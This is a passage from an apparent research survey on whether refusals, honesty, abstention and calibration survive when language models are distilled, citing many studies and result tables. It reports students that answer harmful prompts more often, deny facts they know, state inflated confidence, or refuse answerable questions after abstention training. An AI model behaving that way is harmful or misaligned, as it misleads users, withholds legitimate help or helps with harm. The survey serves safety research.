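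Rath's transfer sets consisted of teachers' answers to 51,760 everyday prompts and contained almost no refusals. The students' new stereotyped answers mostly appeared on questions that the teacher had declined to answer. The teacher therefore had the disposition to refuse, but the chosen prompts rarely elicited it.

Both students kept most of their refusals after distillation because they already had them before training on the teacher's data. Gemma 2 2B initially declined 77 percent of the questions that had no right answer. Over three training runs, distillation changed 10 to 15 percent of those refusals into a choice of one person, compared with 6 to 10 percent in a control student trained on other answers to the same prompts. For Phi-3.5-mini, with one run each, the figures were 6.5 percent after distillation and 2.8 percent in the control.

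The control answers come from the Alpaca dataset, which is model-written, although Rath describes them as human-written. The comparison is therefore closer to one between two teachers than between distillation and human data. It still shows a loss with both sources, and the size of that loss differs by a few points between them.

Rath also measured how much refusals vary by chance, which most studies leave out. When an untrained OLMo 2 1B model was run twice on the same questions with different random seeds, it gave a stereotyped answer on the second run to 27 percent of the questions it had declined on the first. For Gemma and Phi, the figure was below 1 percent. Without this check, a researcher could mistake random variation for damage from distillation.

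The agencies saw more drastic losses, such as a synthetic population with no children. When the training data leaves out a context, a student model falls back on its earlier behavior in that context, weakened by what it has learned since.

### Students of a safe teacher that became less safe

One possible solution is to fill the transfer set with responses to harmful prompts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They trained three chat models on responses from a teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, to about 28,000 unsafe or sensitive prompts in ten languages. The test used 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages, six of which did not appear in the training data. The teacher gave unsafe answers to only 3.1 percent of the test prompts.

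| Student | Unsafe answers before | After, run reported first | After, mean of all runs | After training on plain refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 12.4% (4 runs) | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 19.7% (5 runs) | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 8.6% (5 runs) | 4.0% |

The increases for Gemma and Qwen were significant (p < 0.0001). Llama's was not (p ≈ 0.73), and the mean of its four runs is almost exactly the rate before training. However, Llama's share of safe answers fell from 77.3 to 73.4 percent on average because it more often gave irrelevant or incoherent answers.

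Among larger students, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.2 to 11.6 percent in Llama 2 13B and from 4.8 to 11.6 percent in Gemma 3 12B. In Qwen3 14B it rose only from 6.9 to 7.7 percent, which could be chance. Training all the weights of Gemma 2 2B led to 19.8 percent unsafe answers, close to the rate with a LoRA adapter.

A safe teacher like o1-mini may have produced less safe students because they learned to engage with dangerous subjects without learning where the teacher stops. Instead of refusing, o1-mini carefully discussed some prompts at length, such as those that asked about controversial history or contained multiple-choice questions about safety. An automated judge classified 57 percent of its responses as plain refusals and 33 percent as borderline, meaning safe but close to harmful material.

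The last column of the table supports this explanation. Students trained only on the plain refusals gave fewer unsafe answers than before training in two cases out of three, and Gemma's increase was less than half as large. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to removing the borderline responses. But they also removed the remaining 10 percent, which includes irrelevant answers and answers that complied with a harmful request, and this may have contributed. A student trained only on refusals might also refuse harmless questions, which a test made up of harmful prompts cannot detect.

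*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar problem in students trained on a reasoning model's safe responses. The teacher's reasoning sometimes included hesitation about whether to help with a harmful request before the refusal, and this hesitation was a major cause of harmful answers in the students. Removing every response with a risky reasoning pattern would have left only 6.6 percent of the data.

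Evidence for the agencies' small-group effect is mixed in languages with little training text. Qwen's unsafe answers rose by 6.1 points in these languages and by 1.7 points in widely used ones, but part of the larger increase came from better fluency. Before training, 87 percent of Qwen's answers in Swahili were unusable, and some of those became coherent and unsafe. Gemma got much worse in all groups of languages. Llama's unsafe answers fell by about 3 points in Swahili and Javanese, although neither language was in the training data.

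### A teacher that refuses poorly

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) distilled the medical model Meditron-7B into Llama 3 8B with 25,000 ordinary medical questions. They then gave the teacher, the student and the untuned Llama model 50 harmful medical prompts, and an automated classifier marked the answers as safe or unsafe. They later repeated the test with 5,000 generated prompts.

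| Model | Unsafe answers to 50 prompts | Failed to refuse, same 50 prompts | Unsafe answers to 5,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 33 (66%) | 14% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3 8B before training | 23 (46%) | 78% | 47.7% |
| Student | 43 (86%) | 94% | 65.3% |

The teacher model in Jahan and Sun's study answered 33 of 50 harmful prompts unsafely, so it had few good refusals to pass on. Even a perfect copy of it would have been less safe than the untuned Llama model. Jahan and Sun conclude that medical skill transfers while safety does not, but their result is weak evidence on whether a student would lose the refusals of a safer teacher.

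The teacher's refusal rate also conflicts with the safety classifier's results. If Meditron failed to refuse only 14 percent of the prompts, at least 26 of its answers counted as both refusals and unsafe. Some may have been warnings that still contained dangerous details. The student lost many good refusals if the refusal rate is the better measure, but mostly copied the teacher's unsafe behavior if the classifier is right.

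The student's verdicts matched the teacher's on 40 prompts and the untuned model's on only 28 because the teacher was unsafe more often. These totals imply that the student was unsafe on all 33 prompts where the teacher was unsafe and on 22 of the 23 where the untuned model was. The student answered almost everything, so its higher agreement with the teacher doesn't settle whether its behavior came from the teacher.

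The larger test is better evidence that something besides imitation was involved. The teacher and the untuned model had nearly the same rate of unsafe answers, and the student's rate was more than 16 points higher than either. Erosion of the untuned model's safe behavior can explain that increase, but copying the teacher can't. The erosion wasn't limited to refusals. The untuned model refused only 11 of the 50 prompts, so at least 16 of its 27 safe answers were safe for some other reason, such as being too vague to be useful. Training on medical answers may have made the student more direct.

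It is also unclear how closely the student copied its teacher, Meditron. On harmless medical questions, the student's answers were less similar to Meditron's than the untuned model's were by one standard measure of similarity in meaning (0.42 against 0.50), but slightly more similar by another (0.35 against 0.32).

A student model that matches a poor teacher's refusal rate has preserved the disposition, and the fault lies in the choice of teacher. Statistical agencies face the same problem when they make synthetic data from a flawed original. The synthetic German business file, for example, reproduced a 1993 jump in job creation that reflected added records rather than new jobs, and a test of fidelity would count this as a success.

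### Released reasoning models

In 2025 DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, largely from its reasoning model R1. These models let researchers study distillation as a company carried it out. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) used a Chinese safety benchmark to compare the six with models they say DeepSeek used as starting points.

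On average, the students refused 59.4 percent of the risky questions, compared with 60.7 percent for the starting models. The share of harmful answers fell from 5.6 to 3.1 percent. Going by these averages, refusals survived almost intact.

The overall averages combine opposite changes in the two areas tested. On questions that involved discrimination, the refusal rate fell in all six models, from an average of about 30 percent to 24 percent. On questions that violated the benchmark's standards on values, such as those about violence or separatism, the average rose from about 83 to 85 percent. Among narrower categories, each model's biggest drop was for a kind of discrimination. These drops ranged from 14 points in the largest model to 65 points in the smallest, where the category was discrimination over health.

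This resembles the synthetic coronavirus data, which was least reliable for zip codes with few tests. The largest falls in refusal rate are probably exaggerated. Judging by the percentages, each category had only 20 or 30 questions, and with 17 categories that small, the worst result will be partly due to chance. But chance is less likely to explain why the worst category fell under discrimination for all six models. The starting models had refused least often there, so those refusals may have been the easiest to lose.

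The comparison also depends on the starting models. Zhang, Lei and colleagues used the developers' chat-trained versions. If DeepSeek started some of its students from versions with only pretraining, the differences for those students reflect two kinds of later training rather than a loss of refusals.

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also compared the largest student with its starting model, Llama 3.3 70B. The study tested both in English, along with R1 itself, DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model handled safely.

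| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Student of R1 | R1 (teacher) | V3 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of laws and company policies | 52.9 | 46.0 | 51.6 | 38.8 | 70.1 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 22.3 | 7.4 | 14.6 | 80.9 |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4 | 43.2 | 49.6 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Deceptive messages to a victim | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 |

The student was less safe than its starting model, Llama, on every test, but probably for different reasons. On laws and policies, its teacher, R1, was almost as safe as Llama, and the student was clearly less safe than both. Learning from a less safe teacher can't explain that result, so erosion of Llama's caution is the more likely cause. On the code interpreter test, R1 was much less safe than Llama, and the student may well have learned some of its unsafe behavior from R1. On cyberattacks, the student stayed much closer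 to Llama than to R1, so it kept a good part of Llama's caution.

Results on the policy test again varied by category. The student was more than 20 points less safe than Llama in areas such as security risks, but 11 points safer on hate and toxicity. It also fully refused slightly more harmless prompts, 4.4 percent against 2.4. With 250 prompts that difference could be chance, but the student did not simply become more willing to answer everything. The worked example of a rule with two features also had both missing and misplaced refusals.

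The same student refused slightly more often than Llama in the Chinese test, at 55.1 percent overall against 52.5 percent. Zhang, Lei and colleagues suggest that the Chinese text in DeepSeek's training data made up for Llama's limited exposure to the language. Distillation can therefore weaken a student's refusals in one language but not in another.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that in DeepSeek's eight-billion-parameter Llama student, the decision to refuse depended heavily on the first sentence of the reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI reasoning model, the decision developed more gradually. The paper suggests that a student may learn to imitate the deliberation in its teacher's text without fully acquiring its function, which could make the student's refusals fragile. The two models differ in many other respects, so this is only a hypothesis.

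### The claim that copied models lack safeguards

US laboratories have cited the loss of refusals as an argument against unauthorized distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards" and that dangerous capabilities could spread with many protections removed entirely. The wording was milder by October, when Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) described developers who copy capabilities without creating "proportionally robust safeguards".

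DeepSeek's models allow a rough test of both claims. According to a September 2026 advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek has run organized campaigns since at least 2024 to distill US models and train R1 and V3. Both did far worse than o3-mini on most of the tests by Zhou and colleagues. In an adversarial test by Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania, cited by Zhang, Lei and colleagues, R1 failed on all 50 harmful prompts.

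These results fit the milder claim, since R1 and V3 had some safeguards but much weaker ones than o3-mini's. They don't show that distillation was the reason, because Llama 3.3, Meta's own chat model, scored about the same as R1 on laws and policies and almost as badly on deceptive messages. A developer that invests little in safety training will get a permissive model whether or not it trains on a copied transfer set. The tests date from early 2025 and cover only the first versions of R1.

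The controlled studies support a narrower claim, that distillation does not reliably transfer refusals along with skills. According to Anthropic, the campaigns against Claude concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use. A transfer set focused on these skills would contain few refusals of dangerous requests, so the student model would have little chance to learn them. If a lab also protects its model with a separate filter, distillation could not copy that filter.

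The copying developer's further training matters at least as much. Zhang, Lei and colleagues trained DeepSeek's six students further on data that included safety examples, and the students' average refusal rate rose to 66.9 percent, higher than the starting models' average. A developer can also choose what its models refuse. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

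## Whether honesty carries over

A censored model sometimes goes further than declining a question and denies facts that it knows. Censorship can therefore be a matter of honesty as well as refusal. Honesty in a language model covers at least three separate dispositions:

1. Not denying what the model knows.
2. Admitting what the model doesn't know.
3. Stating a level of confidence that matches how often the model is right, called calibration.

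A student can learn the first, or its opposite, from its teacher's answers like any other habit. The second and third usually depend on what the student itself knows. The teacher's answers contain no information about that, so even a perfectly honest teacher can produce a student that makes things up.

### Denial of known facts

To study denial, researchers need questions that a model answers falsely despite having learned the true answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) finds such questions in subjects that Chinese developers train their models to censor. Qwen3 models often make false statements about Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests, but they sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they have learned the facts.

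The test has 90 questions on 12 subjects, with more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored OpenAI model's answers and checked by a Google model. An automated rater records whether a response mentions, contradicts or omits each fact. Casademunt and colleagues chose questions that Qwen3 32B had answered especially inaccurately, so the results overstate how often it contradicts facts on these subjects in general.

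The open-model replication of the Gemini experiments used this test to see whether denial passes from one model family to another. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44 percent of the facts. The student was a pretrained Llama-3.2-3B, because the pretrained Qwen model already showed a lot of censorship. The student trained on the teacher's answers to 20,000 prompts from the same Olmo data as before.

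| Training data for the Llama student | Facts denied |
|---|---|
| None | about 1% |
| Qwen's answers to ordinary prompts | about 35% |
| The same, plus 660 prompts about China answered by Qwen | 48% |
| The same, plus 660 prompts about China answered by an honest teacher | about 5% |

A classifier flagged only 4 of the 20,000 ordinary prompts and answers as sensitive in China. A student trained without those 4 still denied about 35 percent of the facts, so it learned the denial from answers about other topics.

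It is unclear which other content is responsible, but early follow-up work suggests that it may be more general political content. For example, a cautious answer about protests in another country could teach a student to take the government's side, and a search for Chinese subjects would miss it. Political content would then have the same role here as role-play had in the blackmail experiments.

As in those experiments, honest answers to the right prompts worked much better than deletion. In the weighted-average model used earlier for blackmail, a fall from 35 to 5 percent means that the 660 new prompts had about 86 percent of the weight, although they were only 3 percent of the data. To raise the student's rate to 48 percent with that weight, Qwen's answers to the same prompts would have to express denial about 50 percent of the time, which is fairly close to the teacher's measured rate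 of 44 percent.

Ignorance, as opposed to denial, probably explains only a small part of the increase from 1 to 35 percent. A pretrained model that says little about a subject can't contradict many facts, while a small model that has learned to answer at length will get some facts wrong by accident. But the honest baselines in this experiment were only around 5 percent.

Another experiment found no transfer of censorship. CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco, trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on financial problems with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher. It compared answers to 152 pairs of questions. Each pair matched a question about China with one about a similar subject elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor. Founder Cyril Gorlla reports in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* that the teacher's scores for the two kinds of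 question differed by 45 points on the core political pairs. Every student stayed within 1 point of the model it started from.

The training data consisted of only a few hundred examples, which were narrow and contained nothing sensitive in China. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that CTGT tested a single pairing of models and didn't establish why the censorship failed to transfer. CTGT also sells distilled models, although it doesn't use Chinese models to make them. The result is good evidence that a company can distill a narrow skill from a censored teacher without acquiring the censorship, but weak evidence that the same holds for broader training data.

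Casademunt and colleagues considered studying the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, but left it out because it made false statements much less often than R1 did. They suggest this may be because the Llama model it started from was uncensored. The distilled model had trained on far more examples than the small Llama student that learned to deny facts.

The students' earlier training may explain these differences. The student that acquired the most denial had only been pretrained, while the gpt-oss models and R1's student had already learned to answer questions as assistants. Earlier training also preserved some students' refusals. However, the three cases also differ in model size, subject matter and training method, so this explanation is tentative.

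### Why a student can't copy the limits of its teacher's knowledge

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that truthful training data can teach a model to make things up, according to a summary by the technology news site The Decoder. Suppose a training example pairs a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film with the correct answer, "Solo". The example teaches a model that learned the title in pretraining to report what it has learned, but it teaches any other model to answer questions whose answers it hasn't learned.

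Neither the people who write training data nor a teacher model has information about which facts the student model has learned. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate (state invented facts) more often, because they have learned fewer facts than ChatGPT. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, adds that the opposite error is possible. If the teacher says "I don't know" to a question that the student could have answered, the student learns to withhold information it has.

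A small example shows how large the two errors can be. Suppose a teacher answers every question it knows and admits ignorance on all the others. Here is how 1,000 questions divide between what the teacher knows and what the student knows:

| | Student knows | Student doesn't know | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher knows, and answers | 450 | 350 | 800 |
| Teacher doesn't know, and says so | 50 | 150 | 200 |
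| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Now suppose the student learns exactly which questions the teacher answers and which it declines, but learns no new facts. It attempts the same 800 questions as the teacher and invents answers to 350 of them. It also declines 50 questions it could have answered.

A comparison of the two models question by question would find that they decline exactly the same ones. But honesty requires a model to decline when it doesn't know the answer itself. The teacher does this every time, while the student's rate is

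$$r_S(\text{decline} \mid \text{student doesn't know}) = \frac{150}{500} = 30\%$$

The student still declines 10 percent of the time when it knows the answer. Its rate of declining differs by only 20 percentage points between questions it can and can't answer, compared with 100 points for the teacher.

Those 20 points remain because the teacher and student tend to know the same things. The student's knowledge is connected to the training data only through other variables, so if it were unrelated to the teacher's knowledge, the student would decline equally often whether or not it knew the answer.

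Filtering can remove even this weak connection. If a developer keeps only correct answers, the filter discards the 200 admissions of ignorance. A student model that had not already learned to decline questions would then attempt all 1,000 and invent answers to 500.

Commenters on Goldberg's essay objected that fine-tuning changes a model's knowledge as well as its behavior, so training can also teach the student the missing facts. This is true if the facts appear in the transfer set and the training method passes them on. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) describes a case in which the method did not. A Qwen3-4B student had to look up a series of artificial facts and use each result in the next step. It trained on its own attempts, with a penalty for text to which the teacher assigned low probability. The student always followed the teacher's format,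 but most of the values it filled in were wrong.

When the training instead penalized the student for giving low probability to what the teacher would write, the student learned the correct values. But no transfer set contains every fact that users will ask about. When users ask about a missing fact, the student still tends to answer, as the teacher does, but it lacks the teacher's knowledge.

Distillation may also be worst at teaching the facts the teacher is least sure of. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) studied students that learn from a teacher's token probabilities. Where the teacher was most uncertain, the training signal for the correct answer was only about half as strong as in ordinary training on text. The students fell furthest behind on those facts, which are probably the ones where admitting ignorance matters most.

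A teacher's probabilities also don't always favor a student's correct answers over its false ones. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Distillation Traps and Guards* by comparing right and wrong answers from the same student. With a Qwen3-32B teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the teacher's probabilities favored the wrong answer on 35 to 38 percent of mathematics prompts and 66 percent of prompts from a difficult knowledge test. Training on those probabilities could therefore reward some of the student's mistakes.

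Another commenter on Goldberg's essay raised a more serious objection, that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper found supervised fine-tuning reduced hallucination. Fine-tuning can evidently reduce hallucination overall, perhaps because a pretrained model has no particular tendency to answer truthfully. Schulman's argument explains one way fine-tuning can increase hallucination, but it isn't enough to predict which effect will be larger for a given student model.

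### Abstention after distillation

Experiments on abstention (declining to give a definite answer) mostly use questions that nobody could answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. One is how much of a drug to give a dog, given the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

In one study, two reasoning models abstained from answering 24 percent less often on average than the chat models from which they were fine-tuned. One was the Llama student of R1, and the other was s1.1, a Qwen2.5 model also trained on reasoning written by another model. The decline in abstention appeared even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often gave a definite answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning.

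This shows that abstention can decline during distillation, but not that the students copied their teachers. R1 was not tested, so the Llama student may have learned R1's behavior or lost some of its own tendency to abstain. An automated judge identified the abstentions, and it was 88 percent accurate on a sample that people had labeled.

Abstaining should be easier to teach when a question leaves out necessary information than when the student doesn't know a fact. Any reader can see that the question doesn't give the dog's weight, so the teacher and student have the same reason to abstain. In the numerical example, the two models would agree about every question of this kind, and the student would be honest if it copied the teacher.

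Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, taught a model to abstain from unanswerable questions using a single example, a problem about the cost of a payphone call with the initial rate left out. The teacher was a copy of the student with an added instruction to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it wasn't. In each of ten training steps, the student wrote 32 attempts without the instruction and learned to match the teacher's token probabilities.

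On a test of 744 questions, a Qwen3-4B model originally abstained on 47.0 percent of the unanswerable ones. With the instruction, it abstained on 74.8 percent, and after training it abstained on 86.1 percent without the instruction. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6 to 87.1 percent. The improvement extended to history and graduate-level science. It depended on the rate missing from the payphone problem, because when Li and Gu trained the model on a version that included the rate, it abstained on only 45.8 percent of the unanswerable questions.

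The student abstained more than its teacher, perhaps because it trained only on one unanswerable problem. The size of the effect depends on the problem, though. Training on each of six other unanswerable problems gave worse results, and with two of them the student barely improved on the original model.

Li and Gu argue that the model could already detect missing information and only had to learn to act on it. Before training, when the model's reasoning identified missing information, it still made up an answer more than 40% of the time. Training cut that rate nearly tenfold. The teacher and student were the same model, so the experiment doesn't test the harder case, in which the teacher has learned a fact that the student hasn't.

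Training a model to abstain can make it decline too often. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that answer questions using retrieved documents. Two of them, called Trust-Align, were versions of Qwen2.5 fine-tuned to abstain better.

| Model | Declined when it should | Attempted answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | at least 78.7% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | at least 78.7% |
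| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% |

The larger Trust-Align model declined 401 answerable questions. The original Qwen model answered those with 52.4 percent accuracy, so the larger model could probably have answered about half of them correctly. These results don't isolate a teacher's influence, but they show that Goldberg's second error can be as large as the first. A test with only unanswerable questions would have missed these refusals and shown a large improvement.

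### Confidence that belongs to the teacher

The same problem affects stated confidence. Suppose a teacher's answers come with a stated confidence of 90 percent, and about 90 percent of them are correct. A student that copies this stated confidence but gets only 60 percent of its answers right is overconfident by 30 points, even though the statement was accurate for the teacher.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied an extreme case in which the teacher has seen the answer. Teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher also gets a worked solution or other help. Let $\mu(x)$ be the student's probability of answering question $x$ correctly and $\mu_T(x,z)$ the teacher's probability with extra information $z$. If the information helps on average, then

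$$E[\mu_T(x,z) - \mu(x)] > 0$$

A student that learns the teacher's confidence will be overconfident. It can't correct for this from the question alone, because the teacher's confidence depends on information the student won't have.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on two kinds of task. In the corrected version, the student still learned its reasoning from the teacher, but Zhang, Peng and colleagues replaced the confidence statement in the training data with the student's own success rate.

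| Task | Version | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | Before training | 31.0% | 89.7% | +58.7 |
| Science questions | Ordinary self-distillation | 49.1% | 97.2% | +48.1 |
| Science questions | Corrected confidence | 50.0% | 38.2% | −11.8 |
| Tool use | Before training | 64.7% | 97.1% | +32.4 |
| Tool use | Ordinary self-distillation | 67.6% | 99.6% | +32.0 |
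| Tool use | Corrected confidence | 70.6% | 69.9% | −0.7 |

Zhang, Peng and colleagues say that distillation worsens overconfidence, but their figures only partly support this. Confidence rose in every case they tested, yet accuracy rose more, so the gap between them shrank. The clearer damage was that stated confidence became less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. On tool use, a correct answer from Qwen3-8B originally had a 40 percent chance of coming with higher confidence than a wrong one. After ordinary self-distillation, this fell to 8.5 percent because the model was almost always certain. The measure also fell for an Olmo model on science questions but rose in the other two cases.

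A model also has an unstated confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its answer. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) argues that training on a teacher's token probabilities should reduce overconfidence, since they preserve uncertainty that a single written answer leaves out. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026), ten small students of GPT-2 learned from single answers, and all gave a narrower range of responses than their teacher.

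But token probabilities help only if the teacher's own are well calibrated. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) used a teacher that got 44.7 percent of algebra problems right but gave its chosen answers an average probability of 74.5 percent. Most of this overconfidence carried over to its student, which averaged 48 percent confidence and 26.6 percent accuracy. A small classifier trained on the teacher's activations averaged 52 percent confidence and 50.3 percent accuracy, and a student trained on the classifier's probabilities averaged 35.5 percent confidence and 29.4 percent accuracy.

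That student was reasonably well calibrated on average, even though it knew much less than the classifier and nobody had adjusted the data to its knowledge, possibly because a student that can't predict which answer its teacher will favor has to spread its probability over several. But a student can learn to write "90 percent sure" after any answer, regardless of its ability, so good calibration in token probabilities doesn't guarantee that its written statements will be honest.

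Evidence on agents is even scarcer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review, calls the transfer of calibration to smaller student agents "largely untested". It predicts problems on long tasks, because a student's mistakes lead it into situations its teacher rarely encounters. A confidence estimate fitted to the teacher will then be too high in situations that the teacher could handle but the student can't.

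### Labels based on the student's knowledge

The missing variable in all these cases is what the student knows, and a developer can measure it. The simplest way is to ask the student each training question several times and check the answers. If $K$ is the number of attempts and $R_k$ is 1 when attempt $k$ is correct and 0 otherwise, the student's estimated success rate is

$$\hat\mu(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$$

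Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained the student to state this number as its confidence, and found that eight attempts per question were enough. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) uses a similar score to decide how strongly to train on each example, and teaches the model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the knowledge. The score measures degrees of knowledge because earlier research, including a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, found that how well a model already knows a fact affects how it learns from an example.

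In the example with 1,000 questions, this method would change the labels on 400. The labels for the 350 questions that only the teacher can answer would become admissions of ignorance, unless the developer wants to teach the student those facts. The 50 questions that only the student can answer would need real answers, which the teacher can't supply. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) addresses a related problem by letting the student keep its own view when the teacher's guidance is uncertain.

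A student that learns new facts during training may become able to answer a question labeled "I don't know", so a developer should repeat the measurement as training proceeds. The method also requires checking answers, which is easy in mathematics and hard for long responses. According to The Decoder, Schulman noted that long responses are rarely completely wrong and usually mix correct and incorrect statements, so a single score for the whole response doesn't identify the incorrect ones.

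The benefit of correcting confidence extends only partly to new subjects. Zhang, Peng and colleagues trained students on tool use and tested them on chemistry. They grouped answers by stated confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy within the groups. The gap was 60 points after ordinary self-distillation and 36 points with corrected confidence, which is better but still poor.

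Schulman himself proposed using imitation to teach a model how to express doubt and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. This use of reinforcement learning can come with lower accuracy. Qwen3-8B scored 66 and 62 percent on science questions when trained with two reinforcement-learning methods that penalize misplaced confidence, compared with 80 percent when trained with a version of self-distillation with corrected confidence.

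## Generated data aimed at rare cases and values

A statistician who expects a synthetic dataset to misrepresent a small group has two standard remedies. One is to model the group explicitly, for example by adding the missing interaction between topic and intent in the refusal example. The other is to sample the group more heavily than its share of the population, then give its members smaller weights in the analysis so that the totals stay correct. With either remedy, the statistician still needs to check the results for that group separately.

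Developers can do the same with a transfer set, and it may not take much data. Training on honest answers to 660 prompts removed most of a student's denial of facts about China, and Google DeepMind removed blackmail from a student by replacing the responses to 540 role-play prompts. But SFT usually gives every example the same weight, so if the rare case appears too often in the data, the student can learn to respond as if it were the normal one.

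Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (June 2026) describes an attempt to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a question was too vague. Trained on generated examples of this behavior, the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable by itself. The researchers think a model given too much data of the form "if X then Y" learns "always do Y". It also needs enough examples without X to learn the condition.

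### Refusals that a model writes for itself

ThinkSafe, from January 2026, targets refusals in reasoning models, which often answer harmful requests even though they can recognize the harm. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, have the model write its own training data in four steps:

1. Freeze a copy of the model and collect harmful and harmless prompts.
2. Put an instruction before each harmful prompt, stating that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse. The frozen copy writes its reasoning and a refusal. It answers the harmless prompts without any instruction.
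3. Discard every response that a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, judges unsafe.
4. Delete the instruction and train the model on the remaining prompts and responses.

The last step deletes the instruction, so the model trains on refusals that only the requests can explain, and it learns to refuse such requests without the instruction. This deliberately uses the loss of links to anything outside the synthetic file, which was a problem for the statistical agencies.

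The table compares ThinkSafe with other ways of training Qwen3-8B. HarmBench and StrongReject measure how often the model answers harmful requests, and the last column gives average accuracy on four reasoning tests.

| Training data | HarmBench | StrongReject | Harmless prompts refused | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 4.5% | 0.4% | 76.1% |
| Refusals with a fixed line of reasoning | 24.4% | 1.9% | 37.6% | 78.0% |
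| Responses from DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 39.0% | 1.2% | 78.7% |
| 1,000 selected responses from a larger teacher | 24.4% | 1.3% | 6.8% | 78.6% |
| ThinkSafe | 9.1% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 78.4% |

ThinkSafe produced the fewest harmful answers and little over-refusal. Training on R1's responses made the model much worse on StrongReject, which is consistent with R1's poor record of refusing. The improvement from ThinkSafe may be somewhat exaggerated, because Llama-Guard-3 both filtered its training data and graded the answers to harmful requests.

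ThinkSafe also wasn't the safest method for every model. DeepSeek's eight-billion-parameter student gave harmful answers to 27.1 percent of HarmBench requests after ThinkSafe and to 21.3 percent after training on the 1,000 selected responses. But after training on those responses, it also refused 12 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6 percent after ThinkSafe, and its reasoning accuracy fell by about 3 points.

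Why might a model's own refusals do less damage than a better teacher's? Let $p$ be the frozen model's distribution over responses to a prompt, $\alpha$ the share of those responses that pass the safety classifier, and $p^+$ the distribution of the ones that pass. For training responses drawn from any distribution $r$ that always passes, Lee and colleagues show that

$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^+)$$

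The first term is the unavoidable distance created by ruling out unsafe responses. The second is zero only if the training responses are distributed exactly like the model's own safe ones. Another model's responses increase it because the student has to learn that model's manner as well as its refusals. The instruction in ThinkSafe also increases it by changing how the model refuses. The equation measures how far the training data is from the model's own responses, which doesn't by itself determine how well the model reasons afterwards.

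An experiment by Lee and colleagues gives the argument some support. They had Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student each write refusals in this way, then trained each model on the other's data. The DeepSeek model's average failure rate on the safety tests fell by 14.3 points, compared with 8.0 points when it trained on its own data. However, both models got worse at reasoning. The Qwen model lost 22.6 points, compared with only half a point when it trained on its own data. Data from another family can therefore transmit refusals at least as well as self-written data, but it can damage the student's other abilities much more.

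The instruction was essential. In a version without it, the researchers sampled five responses to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. If the model responds safely to a prompt with probability $\alpha$, the prompt is kept with probability $\alpha^5$, which is 77 percent when $\alpha$ is 95 percent but only 3 percent when $\alpha$ is 50 percent. The filter therefore removes the prompts on which the model most needs training. With this version, Qwen3-8B's average failure rate rose slightly, from 19.6 percent before training to 21.3 percent. ThinkSafe, with the instruction, reduced it to 4.5 percent.

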